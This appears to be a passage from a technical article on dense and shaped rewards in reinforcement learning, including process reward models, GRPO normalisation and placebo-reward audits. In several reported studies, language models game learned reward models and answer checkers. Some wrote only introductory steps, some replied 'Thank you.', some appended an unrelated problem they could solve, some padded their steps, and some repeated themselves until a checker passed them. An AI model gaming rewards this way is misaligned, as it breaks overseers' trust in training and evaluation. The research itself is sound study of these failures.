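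A bad first guess does the most harm when it leads away from the solution. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley studied this with simulated robots in mazes, using evolution instead of reinforcement learning. One version of their search kept the robots that finished closest to the goal. Another, novelty search, ignored the goal and kept the robots that finished where earlier robots had not. In a maze with dead ends close to the goal, selecting for closeness usually got stuck in them, while novelty search usually found the way through. Such a maze is called deceptive because getting closer by the chosen measure takes the robot further from a solution.

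The same thing can happen with a potential that satisfies every condition of the theorem. Suppose the way to the goal takes eight moves, each a choice between two directions, and the first four lead away from the goal and the last four toward it. An agent that chooses at random gets all eight right once in 256 attempts on average, so it has a 98% chance of reaching the goal within 1,000 attempts. Let the potential be the negative of the straight-line distance to the goal, and suppose the agent has learned early in training to move closer 90% of the time. Its chance of success per attempt is then 0.1⁴ × 0.9⁴, or about 1 in 15,000, and its chance of reaching the goal within 1,000 attempts is about 6%. The best policy under the shaped reward still reaches the goal, but the agent is much less likely to discover it, and until it does, its training data contain only failures.

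A better potential Φ would count the moves left along the corridors, so that every correct move earned a bonus, but a designer who could compute that would already know the route. Rewarding novelty avoids the dead ends without this knowledge, but the bonus depends on where the agent has been, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Also, most new places in a large environment are useless. For example, a booking agent could keep earning the bonus by typing different meaningless text each time.

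There is a little evidence on whether dense rewards narrow exploration in people. In *Exploring Exploration*, Kosoy, Collins and colleagues (2020) had children aged four to six search a virtual maze, sometimes with small rewards marking the way to the goal. In preliminary data, children explored less when they had the trail of rewards. But when the researchers later blocked the route, these children did no worse at finding another. Kosoy and colleagues hypothesized that some trained agents would fail this last test.

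### Step scores from a learned model

When a program can verify progress, designers can limit rewards to verified progress. For mathematical reasoning, they often use a process reward model instead, which is a learned model that scores the intermediate steps of a solution. Unlike rewards in potential-based shaping, a high score for one step is not canceled out later.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a process reward model on human judgements of individual steps and used it to train language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The standard method credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. One of their training examples has nine steps, with these scores:

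0.97, 0.75, 0.99, 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22, −0.32.

The first three steps only describe an approach. The other six carry out the calculation, which first goes wrong at the fifth step. The first step is credited with the sum of all the scores, +2.54, even though the solution fails. The fourth step is correct and scores 0.90, but its credit is −0.17 because of the errors after it. Training on this example makes all three introductory steps more likely and all six solution steps less likely. The introduction alone would have totalled 2.71, more than the full attempt. The models learned to write only this kind of introduction, and one response gave seven steps of advice about trigonometric identities without substituting any numbers.

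The remedy that Cheng and colleagues propose is to value a solution by its worst step. Each step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, and later steps get zero. To implement this without rewriting the training code, they replace each score rᵢ by

rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

and then add up the new scores as before. When T is small, almost all the weight falls on the lowest score. They trained with T = 0.1, but the nine-step example already changes at T = 1: every step gets a negative credit, and the most negative, −0.32, falls on the first wrong step.

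Taking the minimum also limits how large the credit can get. If scores lie between −1 and 1, the sum over n steps can reach n, while the minimum never exceeds 1. A solution with four good steps, scoring 0.9 each, and one bad step, scoring −0.5, shows which kinds of exploitation this prevents:

| Change to the solution | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| Split each good step in two | 6.7 | 0.74 | −0.5 |
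| Leave out the bad step | 3.6 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

Under the minimum, the agent gains nothing by padding a solution with easy steps. It still gains by leaving out any step that might be wrong, and in this example that gain is larger than under the sum.

Both effects appeared in training. With summed scores, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 its average accuracy on five benchmarks had dropped from 39.5% before training to about 30%. Adding a reward for verified answers did not prevent the collapse. With the minimum score, the model reached 49.3%, about the same as the 48.3% it reached with verified answers alone. On one benchmark, using the minimum took about 30% as many training steps as using verified answers alone to reach the same accuracy.

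These scores come from the best saved version of each model, and the run that used only process rewards later got worse. At step 270, its share of correct answers fell sharply while the process reward kept rising. The model had begun to reply with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. This kind of process reward model scores each step without using the steps that follow, so it can give a harmless sentence a high score even when no solution comes after it. Cheng and colleagues saw this failure in every run that relied on process rewards alone.

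Adding correct answers for about 800 of the 8,000 training problems produced the most accurate model, which averaged 53.3% and trained stably. Its five-point lead over training on verified answers alone depends heavily on AMC23, a set of 40 problems. It solved nine more of them, which accounts for 4.5 of the five points. But the combination also did best with the other two models, by 2.7 and 3.8 points.

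A few correct answers do not give complete protection either. In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards, and training collapsed at step 365. This run used the minimum instead of the sum, so summation was not the cause. Until step 360, only wrong answers had been long and repetitive. At step 361, the answer checker began to pass some long, highly repetitive responses as correct, and within five updates the model had learned to repeat itself endlessly. Giving these responses a reward of zero barely helped, because the model switched to repeating itself in near-synonyms, which the repetition detector missed.

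In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) used a different kind of process reward model, which writes a judgement of each step and then a verdict on the whole solution. This reward model was never given the correct answers. The researchers used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on several rewards built from these judgements.

The simplest reward was the verdict alone, and it failed when there were no rules about format. Within 50 to 100 training steps, the average reward reached its maximum of 1.0, while accuracy on test problems fell to nearly zero. The model had learned to attempt the problem and then append an unrelated one that it could solve. In one response, it answered 2.5 instead of 204 when asked how many minutes a walk takes, then correctly multiplied a matrix by −½ and received the full reward. A reward model that gave only a verdict, without judging steps,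 also failed, at about step 400. So this exploit comes from using a learned judge, not from dense feedback itself. Requiring exactly one answer, with nothing after it, stopped the exploit.

Another reward combined the verdict on the whole solution with the share of steps judged correct, weighted 60% and 40%. The table above shows why splitting steps also raises a reward that averages over steps. The model's solutions grew longer during training, and its solution to one problem went from 19 steps to 39, with simple arithmetic spread over several lines. The same thing happened, more severely, with a reward that used a step's judgement only where it agreed with the verdict on the whole solution. The reward model had trouble judging long solutions and marked few of their steps wrong.

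Dividing by the number of steps produced the opposite problem. Each of K steps earns 1/K if correct and −1/K if not, so a fully correct solution earns 1 in total regardless of its length. But the training algorithm then subtracts the average step reward from every step, so a solution with K steps loses that average K times. Suppose a group contains two correct solutions, one written as a single step and the other as ten. The eleven steps earn 2 in total, or 0.18 on average. The single-step solution gets 1 − 0.18 = 0.82, while the ten-step solution, counted from its first step, gets 1 − 1.82 = −0.82, before the algorithm divides both by the same standard deviation. The model learned to put whole solutions into a single step. Cheng and colleagues found the same bias when they subtracted an average for each step, and their model stopped using the blank lines that separate steps.

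Process rewards worked well once format rules blocked these exploits. Rahman and colleagues trained a model using only these rules and the verdict of a reward model that explains its judgements. The trained model averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on verified answers. Its pass@16 was at least as high on all six, so average accuracy rose without a loss of task coverage. However, the format rules block only the exploits that the researchers had noticed.

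### Tuning a reward by trial and error

Most designers find and fix problems in a dense reward by training an agent on it, looking at the result and adjusting the numbers. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way.

Its test environment is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps, and the true objective is to spend as many of them as possible without being hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Each number could take nine values, which gave 5,196 rewards after some obviously wrong combinations were discarded.

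Booth and colleagues call a reward overfit when it suits the training set-up in which the designer tested it and not others. A set-up, in their terms a learning context, consists of the algorithm, its settings and the environment. Write M(r, D) for the average true performance of agents trained on reward r in a collection D of such set-ups. A reward r₁ is overfit to D₁ if there is another reward r₂ with

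M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁) but M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D),

where D is the wider range of set-ups. This is overfitting in its usual sense, with rewards in place of models and set-ups in place of data.

How well a reward worked depended heavily on the discount factor and learning rate. One reward gave the agent 0.1 when it was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 in the other three combinations of hunger and thirst. With a discount factor of 0.8, the agent spent between 86,653 and 101,922 steps without hunger over a whole training run, compared with between 4,965 and 20,234 at 0.99. Across all 5,196 rewards, the ranking under one discount factor or learning rate was almost unrelated to the ranking under another. The rank correlations were between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

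Comparisons between algorithms covered only 107 rewards and gave correlations from −0.08 to 0.25. In the most extreme case, agents trained on the same reward averaged 232,055 steps without hunger with one algorithm and 107 with another. When Booth and colleagues repeated this comparison with 30 new runs per algorithm, the first average was between 94,790 and 182,944 and the second was below 59,114. The difference was real, but picking the most extreme pair had exaggerated it.

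Changing the discount factor can matter so much partly because it changes which exploits yield more return than completing the task. A repeatable bonus of 0.1 on the booking form is worth at most 0.5 with γ = 0.8, which is less than the reward for submitting, but up to 10 with γ = 0.99. A designer who tested only γ = 0.8 would conclude that the reward was safe. Overfitting can also occur without an exploit, such as when one algorithm learns too slowly from a reward.

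Booth and colleagues tested whether people overfit in practice by giving 30 participants an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same environment. Most were PhD students, though a course in reinforcement learning was enough to qualify. They tried about four rewards each. All the available algorithms could learn from the sparse true reward, yet 97% of the participants made it denser.

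Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) overfit. One of them tried a reward that, with a standard algorithm, gave 138,092 steps without hunger, then submitted another that gave 1,031. The 68% depends on a fairly loose criterion, however. A participant counted as overfitting if any reward they abandoned beat their final choice by 20,000 steps, out of a possible million, with any one of three standard algorithms. The final choice could still have been better with the other two.

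The other main result doesn't depend on the learning algorithm, because Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each submitted reward directly. They then compared its performance with that of the best policy for the true reward. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the submitted rewards led to the right behaviour, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. The other 53% failed to describe the task, even though the grid had at most 36 squares.

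The interviews suggest why. Most participants (83%) ranked the four combinations of hunger and thirst from best to worst and assigned rewards in that order. One participant chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty only, 0.3 for hungry only and 1 for neither. Although each number looks sensible, the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink, because the agent collects 0.3 at most steps, while a trip to the food risks a long walk back at −1 per step. Only 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards add up over time. As in the form with a bonus for every fill, the designer judged what a single step was worth and overlooked how often the agent could repeat it.

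The study covers a single environment with an unusually clear objective, so its percentages may not hold for other tasks. Booth and colleagues recommend that designers define two rewards, one to specify the task and one to use as a training setting, like the learning rate. Designers can then change the training reward freely and still measure every agent against the same objective.

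## How can a small dense bonus take over training?

Making a dense reward tiny compared with the reward for success may not prevent it from distorting training with GRPO. Wang trained agents on a reward of 10 for completing a task, plus bonuses totaling at most about 0.1 per attempt. The bonuses still took over training, and the agents stopped completing tasks.

The agents were Qwen3 language models with 1.7, 4 or 8 billion parameters. They worked in ALFWorld, the text-based household simulation that Che and colleagues also used, where a typical task is to heat an apple and put it in the garbage can within 50 steps. At each step, the agent wrote down what it expected to observe next, and a program scored the prediction against what happened. The bonus was the change in this score since the previous step, multiplied by a coefficient λ of 0.1. The idea was that an agent has to remember its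 surroundings to predict them well, and that a better memory should help it complete tasks.

Rises and falls in the score cancel out over an attempt, so the bonus resembles potential-based shaping. But the shaping theorem doesn't cover this bonus, because the score depends on the agent's own predictions as well as the state.

### Why a smaller bonus has the same effect

In an all-fail group, every attempt gets 0 for the outcome, so only the bonuses differ. Write the bonus for attempt i as λuᵢ, where uᵢ is the bonus before scaling. If the uᵢ have mean ū and standard deviation s, the bonuses have mean λū and standard deviation λs. With the tiny constant ε that implementations add to the denominator, GRPO computes

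Âᵢ = (λuᵢ − λū) / (λs + ε) = (uᵢ − ū) / (s + ε/λ).

As long as λs is much larger than ε, the term ε/λ is negligible and λ drops out. Cutting the bonus to a tenth shrinks both the differences between attempts and the standard deviation GRPO divides them by to a tenth.

| Group of four attempts | After subtracting the mean | After dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All fail, with bonuses of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08 | −0.03, −0.01, 0.01, 0.03 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
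| All fail, with bonuses ten times smaller | −0.003, −0.001, 0.001, 0.003 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| The first earns 10 for success, with bonuses as in the first row | 7.47, −2.51, −2.49, −2.47 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.57 |

Before the division, the failed attempt with the largest bonus has an advantage of 0.03, compared with 7.47 for a completed task. After the division, the failed attempt has an advantage of 1.34, not far below the completed task's 1.73. If ε is one millionth, λ would have to drop from 0.1 to about 0.000005 to halve the bonus's effect in the first group.

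In the group with a success, the bonus barely matters, because the success accounts for nearly all of the standard deviation. Wang's condition for the bonus to take over is therefore that the task reward varies little within a group compared with the bonus, with an all-fail group as the extreme case. The bonus must also vary by much more than ε.

Other researchers have published the same algebra. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives the cancellation for models that train on their own agreed answers, and adds that the coefficient generally doesn't cancel when the answer rewards in a group vary. According to *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026), a reward's scale cancels under this normalisation "by construction".

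Dividing by the group's standard deviation does little harm when the reward is only pass-or-fail. In a group of eight with both successes and failures, the standard deviation ranges from 0.33 (one success or one failure) to 0.5 (four of each), so the division changes the relative weight of two groups by a factor of at most 1.51. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on training language models to recommend items, derives this bound and shows that it doesn't hold for fractional rewards. A dense bonus makes the reward fractional, so the standard deviation can be arbitrarily small.

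The table treats each attempt as one sample, but Wang's code pools the individual steps from all attempts in a group. Four attempts of up to 50 steps give up to 200 samples, which share one mean and one standard deviation. Pooling allows much larger advantages because a value can lie at most 1.73 standard deviations from the mean in a set of four, but about 14 in a set of 200. Suppose four of 200 steps earn a bonus of 0.1 and the others earn nothing. The mean is 0.002 and the standard deviation is 0.014, so each of those four steps gets an advantage of 7. In all-fail groups, Wang measured advantages of about ±5 to ±9 when dividing by the standard deviation and ±0.1 without dividing.

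Pooling also removes the protection a designer might expect from bonuses that cancel over an attempt, because the code compares individual steps rather than totals. Steps where the prediction score rises get a positive advantage and steps where it drops get a negative one, so training discourages whatever the agent did when the score dropped. The agent can avoid drops by staying where it can already predict what comes next.

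Wang tested the cancellation by training the 4-billion-parameter model with λ at 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01. The largest advantages in all-fail groups were about 7.2, 9.1 and 7.3, and all three runs collapsed. A weakness of this test is that the agents also received a penalty of 0.1 for each invalid action, which was pooled with the bonus. If the penalty had supplied most of the spread, changing λ would have made no difference either. Wang didn't record how much of the spread came from each. But the runs without a bonus had the same penalty and normalisation, and none collapsed.

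### From predictable steps to no successes

A household agent rarely succeeds early in training, so in many groups every attempt fails. In these groups, the amplified bonus determines which steps training makes more likely, and it favours predictable ones. An agent that keeps to familiar places completes fewer tasks, so more groups fail completely and the bonus influences training even more.

Wang measured this loop in a run with groups of eight. Early on, between 50% and 60% of the groups failed completely. That share rose to 100% and stayed there while success in the regular checks was exactly zero. In healthy runs, the share of groups that failed completely fell to about 25%.

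*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* is named after the model's final behaviour. The dark-room problem is an old objection to the theory that organisms act to minimise surprise, because such an organism should find a dark room and stay there. Wang replayed 12 episodes from a collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter model and 12 from a healthy one. The collapsed model visited 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for the healthy model, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21%. Only 0.5% of its actions were invalid, compared with 17.3% for the healthy model. A designer who watched prediction accuracy and valid actions would have seen both improve while the model solved nothing.

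Once every prediction is correct, the prediction score stops changing and the bonus disappears. All attempts then earn the same reward, so neither the task nor the bonus supplies a gradient that could move the agent out of its routine.

In the two larger models, success first rose faster than in the matching run without a bonus.

| Model size (parameters) | Highest early success | Decline begins | First check at 0% | Final success without the bonus, 140 games |
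|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | no sustained rise | step 15–20 | step 30 | 17.9% |
| 4 billion | 34.4% at step 25 | about step 45 | step 85 | 42.9% |
| 8 billion | 40.6% at step 20 | about step 48 | step 65 | 45.0% |

A designer who compared the two training curves at step 20 or 25 would have concluded that the bonus helped. However, neither peak exceeded what the same model reached without the bonus by the end of training. For the largest model, this became clear only when Wang tested the finished baseline on 140 games and it scored 45.0%. The early peak of 40.6% had looked better than the baseline because the baseline averaged 32.8% in the last checks during training, each of which used just 32 attempts.

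The models' order of collapse contradicted Wang's preregistered prediction that weaker models would collapse sooner and the largest last. Wang now describes a race between learning to predict and learning to do the task, in which the largest model learns both faster. This is a guess made after the fact from three models. The timing also varied widely within one model size. Success in the 4-billion-parameter model first hit zero at step 85 with groups of 4, step 135 with groups of 8, and step 80 with groups of 16.

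### The bonus, the division and the failed groups

To find the cause, Wang changed parts of the training recipe for the 4-billion-parameter model. The end-of-training figures are averages of the last six checks. The other figures come from one test of the final model on 140 games.

| Training | End of training | 140-game test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO, no bonus (baseline) | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| Ordinary GRPO with the bonus throughout | 1.0% | 0.7% |
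| Mean-only normalisation (no division), with the bonus | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| Mean-only normalisation, no bonus | 52.6% | 57.9% |
| Ordinary GRPO with the bonus, all-fail groups dropped | 39.6% | 40.7% |
| Bonus standardised separately, its effect capped at λ | 31.2% | 27.9% |
| Ordinary GRPO with random noise as the bonus | 23.4% | – |

Removing the division was enough to prevent the collapse. The third row ends training two points above the baseline, but mean-only normalisation did at least as well without the bonus, so the bonus added nothing measurable. In the same paper's experiments with predictions as training targets instead of rewards, success rose, but targets without useful content did just as well.

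Dropping all-fail groups also prevented the collapse, which supports the explanation of how it starts. This remedy was only partial, probably because it discarded 23% to 77% of the samples at each update.

To implement this remedy, a designer has to filter groups by their outcomes alone, not by total reward. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares three popular algorithms by what they do with the standard deviation of a group's rewards. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, and DAPO discards groups in which it is zero. With a pass-or-fail reward, DAPO's rule removes every all-fail group. Once a bonus is part of the reward, an all-fail group no longer has a standard deviation of zero, so a filter that checks the total reward would keep it.

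Standardising the bonus separately and limiting its influence did worse than removing the division. At the end of training, a second run scored 42.2%, slightly above its own baseline of 39.1%, but it too fell short in the 140-game test, with 32.1% against 40.7%. The size of the bonus's effect doesn't explain the loss, because the capped bonus contributed between 0.066 and 0.077 to the advantages, less than the 0.098 it contributed without harm under mean-only normalisation. Wang's explanation is that separate standardisation scales even vanishing differences back up to a fixed size, while under mean-only normalisation the bonus's effect shrinks as the differences do.

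Wang also tried the bonus with other training algorithms:

- GiGPO, which adds groups of single steps but keeps the division within groups, collapsed to 0%.
- PPO, which judges attempts with a second network, finished at 37.5%.
- RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others and doesn't divide, reached 40.6%, against 44.8% without the bonus.
- REINFORCE++, which divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, reached 48.4%, against 55.2% without it.

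The last result suggests that dividing by a standard deviation is not harmful in itself. A whole batch usually contains some successes, which keep its standard deviation large and the bonus small. These are single runs, and PPO had no comparison run without the bonus, so they are weak evidence about which algorithm is best. They do show which setups collapsed and which did not, and in both cases where success was also measured without the bonus, adding the bonus did not improve it.

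### Which bonuses are dangerous

A bonus that is the same at every step has no effect under GRPO, because its deviation from the mean is zero. Wang therefore proposes a variance criterion, under which a bonus is dangerous as long as it varies within groups where the task reward hardly does. A large bonus that soon becomes constant can be safer than a small one that keeps varying.

In the noise run, Wang replaced the prediction score with random numbers that varied just as much from step to step. Success ended 26 points below the baseline, so amplified variation does damage even when it carries no information. But success never stayed at zero, and there was no early rise. An agent can't learn to control random numbers, so it gains nothing by settling in a predictable corner. Wang therefore added a second condition for a full collapse, which is that the agent must be able to influence the bonus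 through its behaviour.

Three further bonuses tested the criterion. The first rewarded the agent for reporting confidence. The agent soon reported confidence every time, so the bonus became constant, and the run finished level with the baseline at 49.5%, though it scored only 38.6% on the 140 games. The second rewarded only increases in prediction accuracy. Wang had predicted that it would be safe, since an agent that has mastered prediction can't improve further, but average accuracy levelled off at 92% and fluctuated enough that the agent kept receiving the bonus. Success ended at 28.1%. The third rewarded correct recall. It also kept varying, contrary to Wang's expectation, but the agent did about as well as the baseline in the 140-game test.

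The criterion explains why a constant bonus is safe, but it doesn't reliably predict a collapse. The bonuses for accuracy gains and for recall both met the two conditions, but neither drove success to zero. Wang suggests that a collapse may also require some degenerate behaviour that earns the highest bonus with no downside for the agent, as repeating one predictable action does. No experiment tests this. It is also hard to tell in advance which bonuses will stop varying. Wang predicted this correctly for the confidence bonus but wrongly for the other two, so a designer would have to measure the variation during training.

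### Acting before the collapse

Wang's attempts to rescue collapsed agents failed. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained for another 120 steps on the same reward without recovering. For a 4-billion-parameter model, Wang removed the division 70 steps after a check first found a 0% success rate. The advantages immediately fell from between 5 and 9 to about 0.1, but all 11 checks over the next 50 steps found no successes. The change had removed the pressure towards predictability, but because every attempt at the task still failed, the task reward could not guide the model back to success.

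Gradually reducing λ to zero worked only when the reduction finished early. With a slow schedule, success began to decline at about step 57, when λ was still 0.068, and it didn't recover even in the last 30 or so steps, when λ was below 0.01. With a fast schedule that ended during the early rise, the agent avoided the collapse and finished at 40.1%. This is consistent with the algebra, since lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.068 has practically no effect in a group where only the bonus varies. Removing the bonus altogether does help if it happens while the agent still succeeds at some tasks.

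A designer who wants to keep the bonus therefore needs a warning before the decline. Wang's rule raises an alarm when three things have happened:

- the entropy of the agent's outputs, a measure of how varied they are, has declined;
- prediction accuracy has reached 95%;
- the average episode lasts at least 95% of the maximum length, which in ALFWorld means 47.5 of 50 steps.

Entropy alone is a poor signal of failure, because it also falls when an agent settles on a good strategy. In the run with the bonus but without the division, entropy dropped to 0.095 while success was rising. Low entropy combined with long episodes does indicate failure, because an agent that completes its tasks finishes early.

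Wang set the thresholds on four collapsed runs and then applied the rule once to 14 others. The rule flagged all three collapses, 73, 53 and 13 steps before success fell to nearly zero and stayed there. Among the 11 runs that did not collapse during training, it flagged one, the agent rewarded for reporting confidence. That agent did poorly in the later test, so the alarm may have been partly justified.

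With only three collapses, a rule that caught half of all collapses would still catch all three one time in eight. Entropy patterns in two of the 11 healthy runs also influenced the rule's design, and Wang never applied it to the runs that collapsed later. The rule is also specific to this kind of failure, since an agent that collapsed into ending every episode after one step would never trigger the condition on length.

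### WebShop and independent evidence

Wang repeated the central comparison in WebShop, a simulated online shop in which the agent has 15 steps to find and buy a product that fits a description. The task reward there is graded by how well the purchase matches, so strict all-fail groups don't form, but the bonus was still harmful. In a version with 1,000 products, success at the end of training was 1.0% with the bonus and 60.4% without it. In a version with 1.18 million products and goals written by people, it was 0.5% with the bonus and 29.2% without it.

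In the large shop, the agent with the bonus kept up with the baseline for about 60 training steps, then declined, falling to zero success at about step 105 and staying there. In the small shop, it never got above 9.4%. Wang argues that short episodes with graded scores let the bonus account for most of the variation from the first step. If so, this can happen without all-fail groups, and a fairly easy task doesn't prevent it. Removing the division brought success in the small shop back to 59.4%. Wang didn't run mean-only normalisation without the bonus there, so the test doesn't show whether the bonus was harmless or the better normalisation offset its harm.

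A synthetic environment with hidden rules showed no collapse, but one would have been hard to detect there because the 1.7-billion-parameter model solved only 10.7% of the tasks without a bonus, compared with 7.7% for random valid actions.

All 11 runs that kept the bonus under unmodified normalisation in ALFWorld or WebShop collapsed, across three model sizes, three values of λ and three group sizes. The drops are far larger than the noise in the checks, so chance is not a serious explanation. Finer comparisons are much less certain, because most variants ran only once and healthy runs that differed only in their random seed ended 4 to 17 points apart. The ten-point gap between dropping all-fail groups and the baseline is within that range, and it shrinks to about two points in the 140-game test.

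The study is a preprint by one author. Wang published hashes of the predictions before the runs finished, so readers can check that they weren't rewritten afterwards, and the published list includes the failures. This guards against some kinds of selective reporting but doesn't replace independent replication. All the main comparisons use one model family and one general kind of bonus, built from the agent's predictions or its reports about itself. In the July 2026 version, Wang claimed that the recipe "does not merely fail -- it destroys the policy" under GRPO. In the later version, Wang limits the claim to runs that keep the bonus and the standard normalisation without any countermeasure, and acknowledges that other teams have used prediction rewards successfully.

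The training budget was a quarter of the usual one, with 32 attempts per update instead of 128. With full budgets and other models, ordinary GRPO has reached success rates between 73% and 83% in ALFWorld. If all tasks were equally hard, an agent that succeeded 30% of the time would fail all four attempts in 24% of its groups, and one that succeeded 75% of the time would do so in only 0.4%. An agent with a full budget might therefore get past the stage when many groups fail every attempt before the bonus takes over. But it would also learn to predict faster, and Wang didn't run the bonus at full budget.

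No other group appears to have repeated the experiment, but related work supports parts of the mechanism. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, the reward for a recommendation was the share of people who had named the item. When one recommendation in a group matched the choice of 1 person out of 40 and the rest matched none, dividing by the standard deviation gave it the same advantage as if it had matched all 40. One model with 3 billion parameters diverged after about 850 steps, but another trained with a length control did not. The paper describes the amplification as a worst case, not the typical outcome, and dividing within groups even improved results at that smaller size. Wang also accepts that the division is useful when the variation within a group reflects how well the agent did the task.

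The division can also do damage without any collapse. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained a language model to forecast events, in pairs of runs that differed only in whether GRPO divided by the standard deviation. With the division, the stated probabilities became too extreme and scored progressively worse, while the share of correct top forecasts stayed about the same. However, these runs used a forecasting reward with no added bonus.

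In the closest independent experiment, Che and colleagues also used GRPO to reward predictions in ALFWorld, but success rose. The share of steps their agent spent in repeated cycles fell from 24.7% to 3.3%, whereas it rose in Wang's collapsed runs. However, Che and colleagues trained on 20,000 steps that another model had recorded in advance, and they gave no reward for completing tasks. Their agent couldn't choose which situations it had to predict, so it couldn't make prediction easier by staying in one place. In Wang's experiments, the agent's own actions determined what it had to predict next.

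## Do the gains come from the information in the feedback?

When a dense reward improves an agent, the improvement may come from the training process and not from the information in the reward. Researchers can test this with a placebo reward, which removes the useful information, for example by shuffling the rewards or replacing them with coin flips. If the placebo improves the agent just as much, the information doesn't explain the improvement.

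### Four versions of one agent

Che and colleagues applied this test to a published method, RWML, which rewards an agent for predicting what it will observe next. They started from one language model with 7 billion parameters and compared four conditions:

- *No training.* This is the original model.
- *True observation.* The model reads a task, the history so far and an action, and predicts what the environment will return. It earns 1 if the prediction is close enough in meaning to the real result and 0 otherwise. (The test is a cosine similarity above 0.8 between numerical representations of the two texts.)
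- *Wrong observation.* The scoring is the same, but the target is a real observation from a different step in the data.
- *Coin flip.* The model earns 1 or 0 with equal probability, whatever it writes.

The three trained versions had the same prompts, GRPO settings and number of updates, and none of them received any reward for completing a task. When the targets are wrong observations, the model can still increase its reward by writing in the style of the environment. Assigning rewards by coin flip removes that incentive too.

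The agents then attempted household tasks in ALFWorld, 64 times each. In the harder version of the test, the prompt explains the form of each command but doesn't list the commands allowed at that moment.

| Training | Correct predictions | Failed actions, no list | pass@1, no list | pass@64, no list | pass@1, with list | pass@64, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.75% | 98.38% | 0.02% | 1.09% | 11.48% | 56.20% |
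| True observation | 57.00% | 65.32% | 8.95% | 52.92% | 37.30% | 83.94% |
| Wrong observation | 27.25% | 49.61% | 14.52% | 70.80% | 34.55% | 83.21% |
| Coin flip | 52.75% | 55.73% | 14.34% | 74.09% | 30.41% | 87.23% |

Without the list, training on true observations raised task coverage from 1.09% to 52.92%. The percentages fit a test set of 274 tasks, so the agent went from solving 3 tasks to solving 145. But the agent trained on wrong observations solved 194, and the one trained on coin flips solved 203, so the gain from true observations is not strong evidence that learning to predict helps an agent act.

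Prediction accuracy did not track success either. A separate language model judged the agents' predictions on 1,200 steps held out from training. The agent trained on wrong observations predicted much less accurately than the untrained model, yet it solved more tasks than the agent with the best predictions. In one episode, the agent had to heat an apple. It reasoned that the microwave wouldn't work, considered the stove, then tried the microwave anyway and succeeded.

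Nearly all of the untrained model's steps failed because the output was unreadable, the command was malformed or the action was impossible in the current state. All three kinds of training reduced these failures, and training on true observations reduced them least.

With the list, the true observations did give the highest pass@1, but not the highest pass@64. Their lead over wrong observations was under three points at one attempt and had disappeared by eight attempts. So correct information may have made the agent more likely to succeed on a single attempt, but it did not widen the range of tasks the agent could solve.

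In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, the four agents solved 9.5%, 11.5%, 14.5% and 16.0% of 200 tasks within 64 attempts, in the same order as in the table. Training on true observations again gave the best pass@1, but only 1.65%, compared with 1.25% for coin flips. Prediction accuracy was 72% after training on true observations and 10% after training on wrong ones. The share of failed actions fell from 86% without training to 76% with true observations, 71% with wrong ones and 69% with coin flips.

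### What the placebos rule out

Che and colleagues compared task coverage using McNemar's test, which considers only the tasks that one agent solved and the other did not. If two agents are equally good, each should solve about half of these tasks. The audit gives no p-value for true observations against either placebo, but the totals limit what it could be. Without the list, the two agents that solved 145 and 203 tasks differed on at most 200 tasks, with a split of 71 to 129. Even in that case, equally good agents would produce such an uneven split less than once in 1,000 comparisons. With the list, the totals are 230 and 239, and the p-value could be anywhere from 0.004 to 0.37, depending on how many tasks both agents solved.

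This test accounts for chance in the attempts and tasks but not in training, and the audit reports one training run per condition. In Wang's ALFWorld experiments, healthy runs that differed only in their random seed finished as much as 17 points apart. The 21-point coverage gap without the list is larger, but the three-point gap with the list is too small to interpret.

In another placebo test, Che and colleagues scored predictions against the true observations and then shuffled the scores within each group, so a prediction could receive another's score. With the list, shuffling lowered pass@1 from 37.30% to 28.43% and pass@64 from 83.94% to 71.53%. Without the list, pass@64 fell from 52.92% to 44.89%. Both declines in pass@64 were statistically significant (p < 0.012 after correction for multiple tests). The information in the reward therefore improved both measures relative to shuffled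 scores, but relative to coin flips it improved only pass@1, and only with the list.

Neither shuffled scores nor coin flips contain any information about which prediction in a group was better, but agents trained on them differ in coverage by 16 points with the list and 29 points without it. One possible reason is that coin flips provide a gradient in almost every group, because eight flips almost always include both heads and tails. Shuffled scores, like unshuffled ones, provide no gradient when all eight predictions match the target or all miss it. Chance differences between single runs could also contribute.

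Shuffling the scores for wrong observations lowered coverage by 7.7 points in both versions of the test while raising prediction accuracy from 27% to 50%. These results are harder to explain by information about the world. Apparently, consistently rewarding some responses over others can help even if the standard is wrong.

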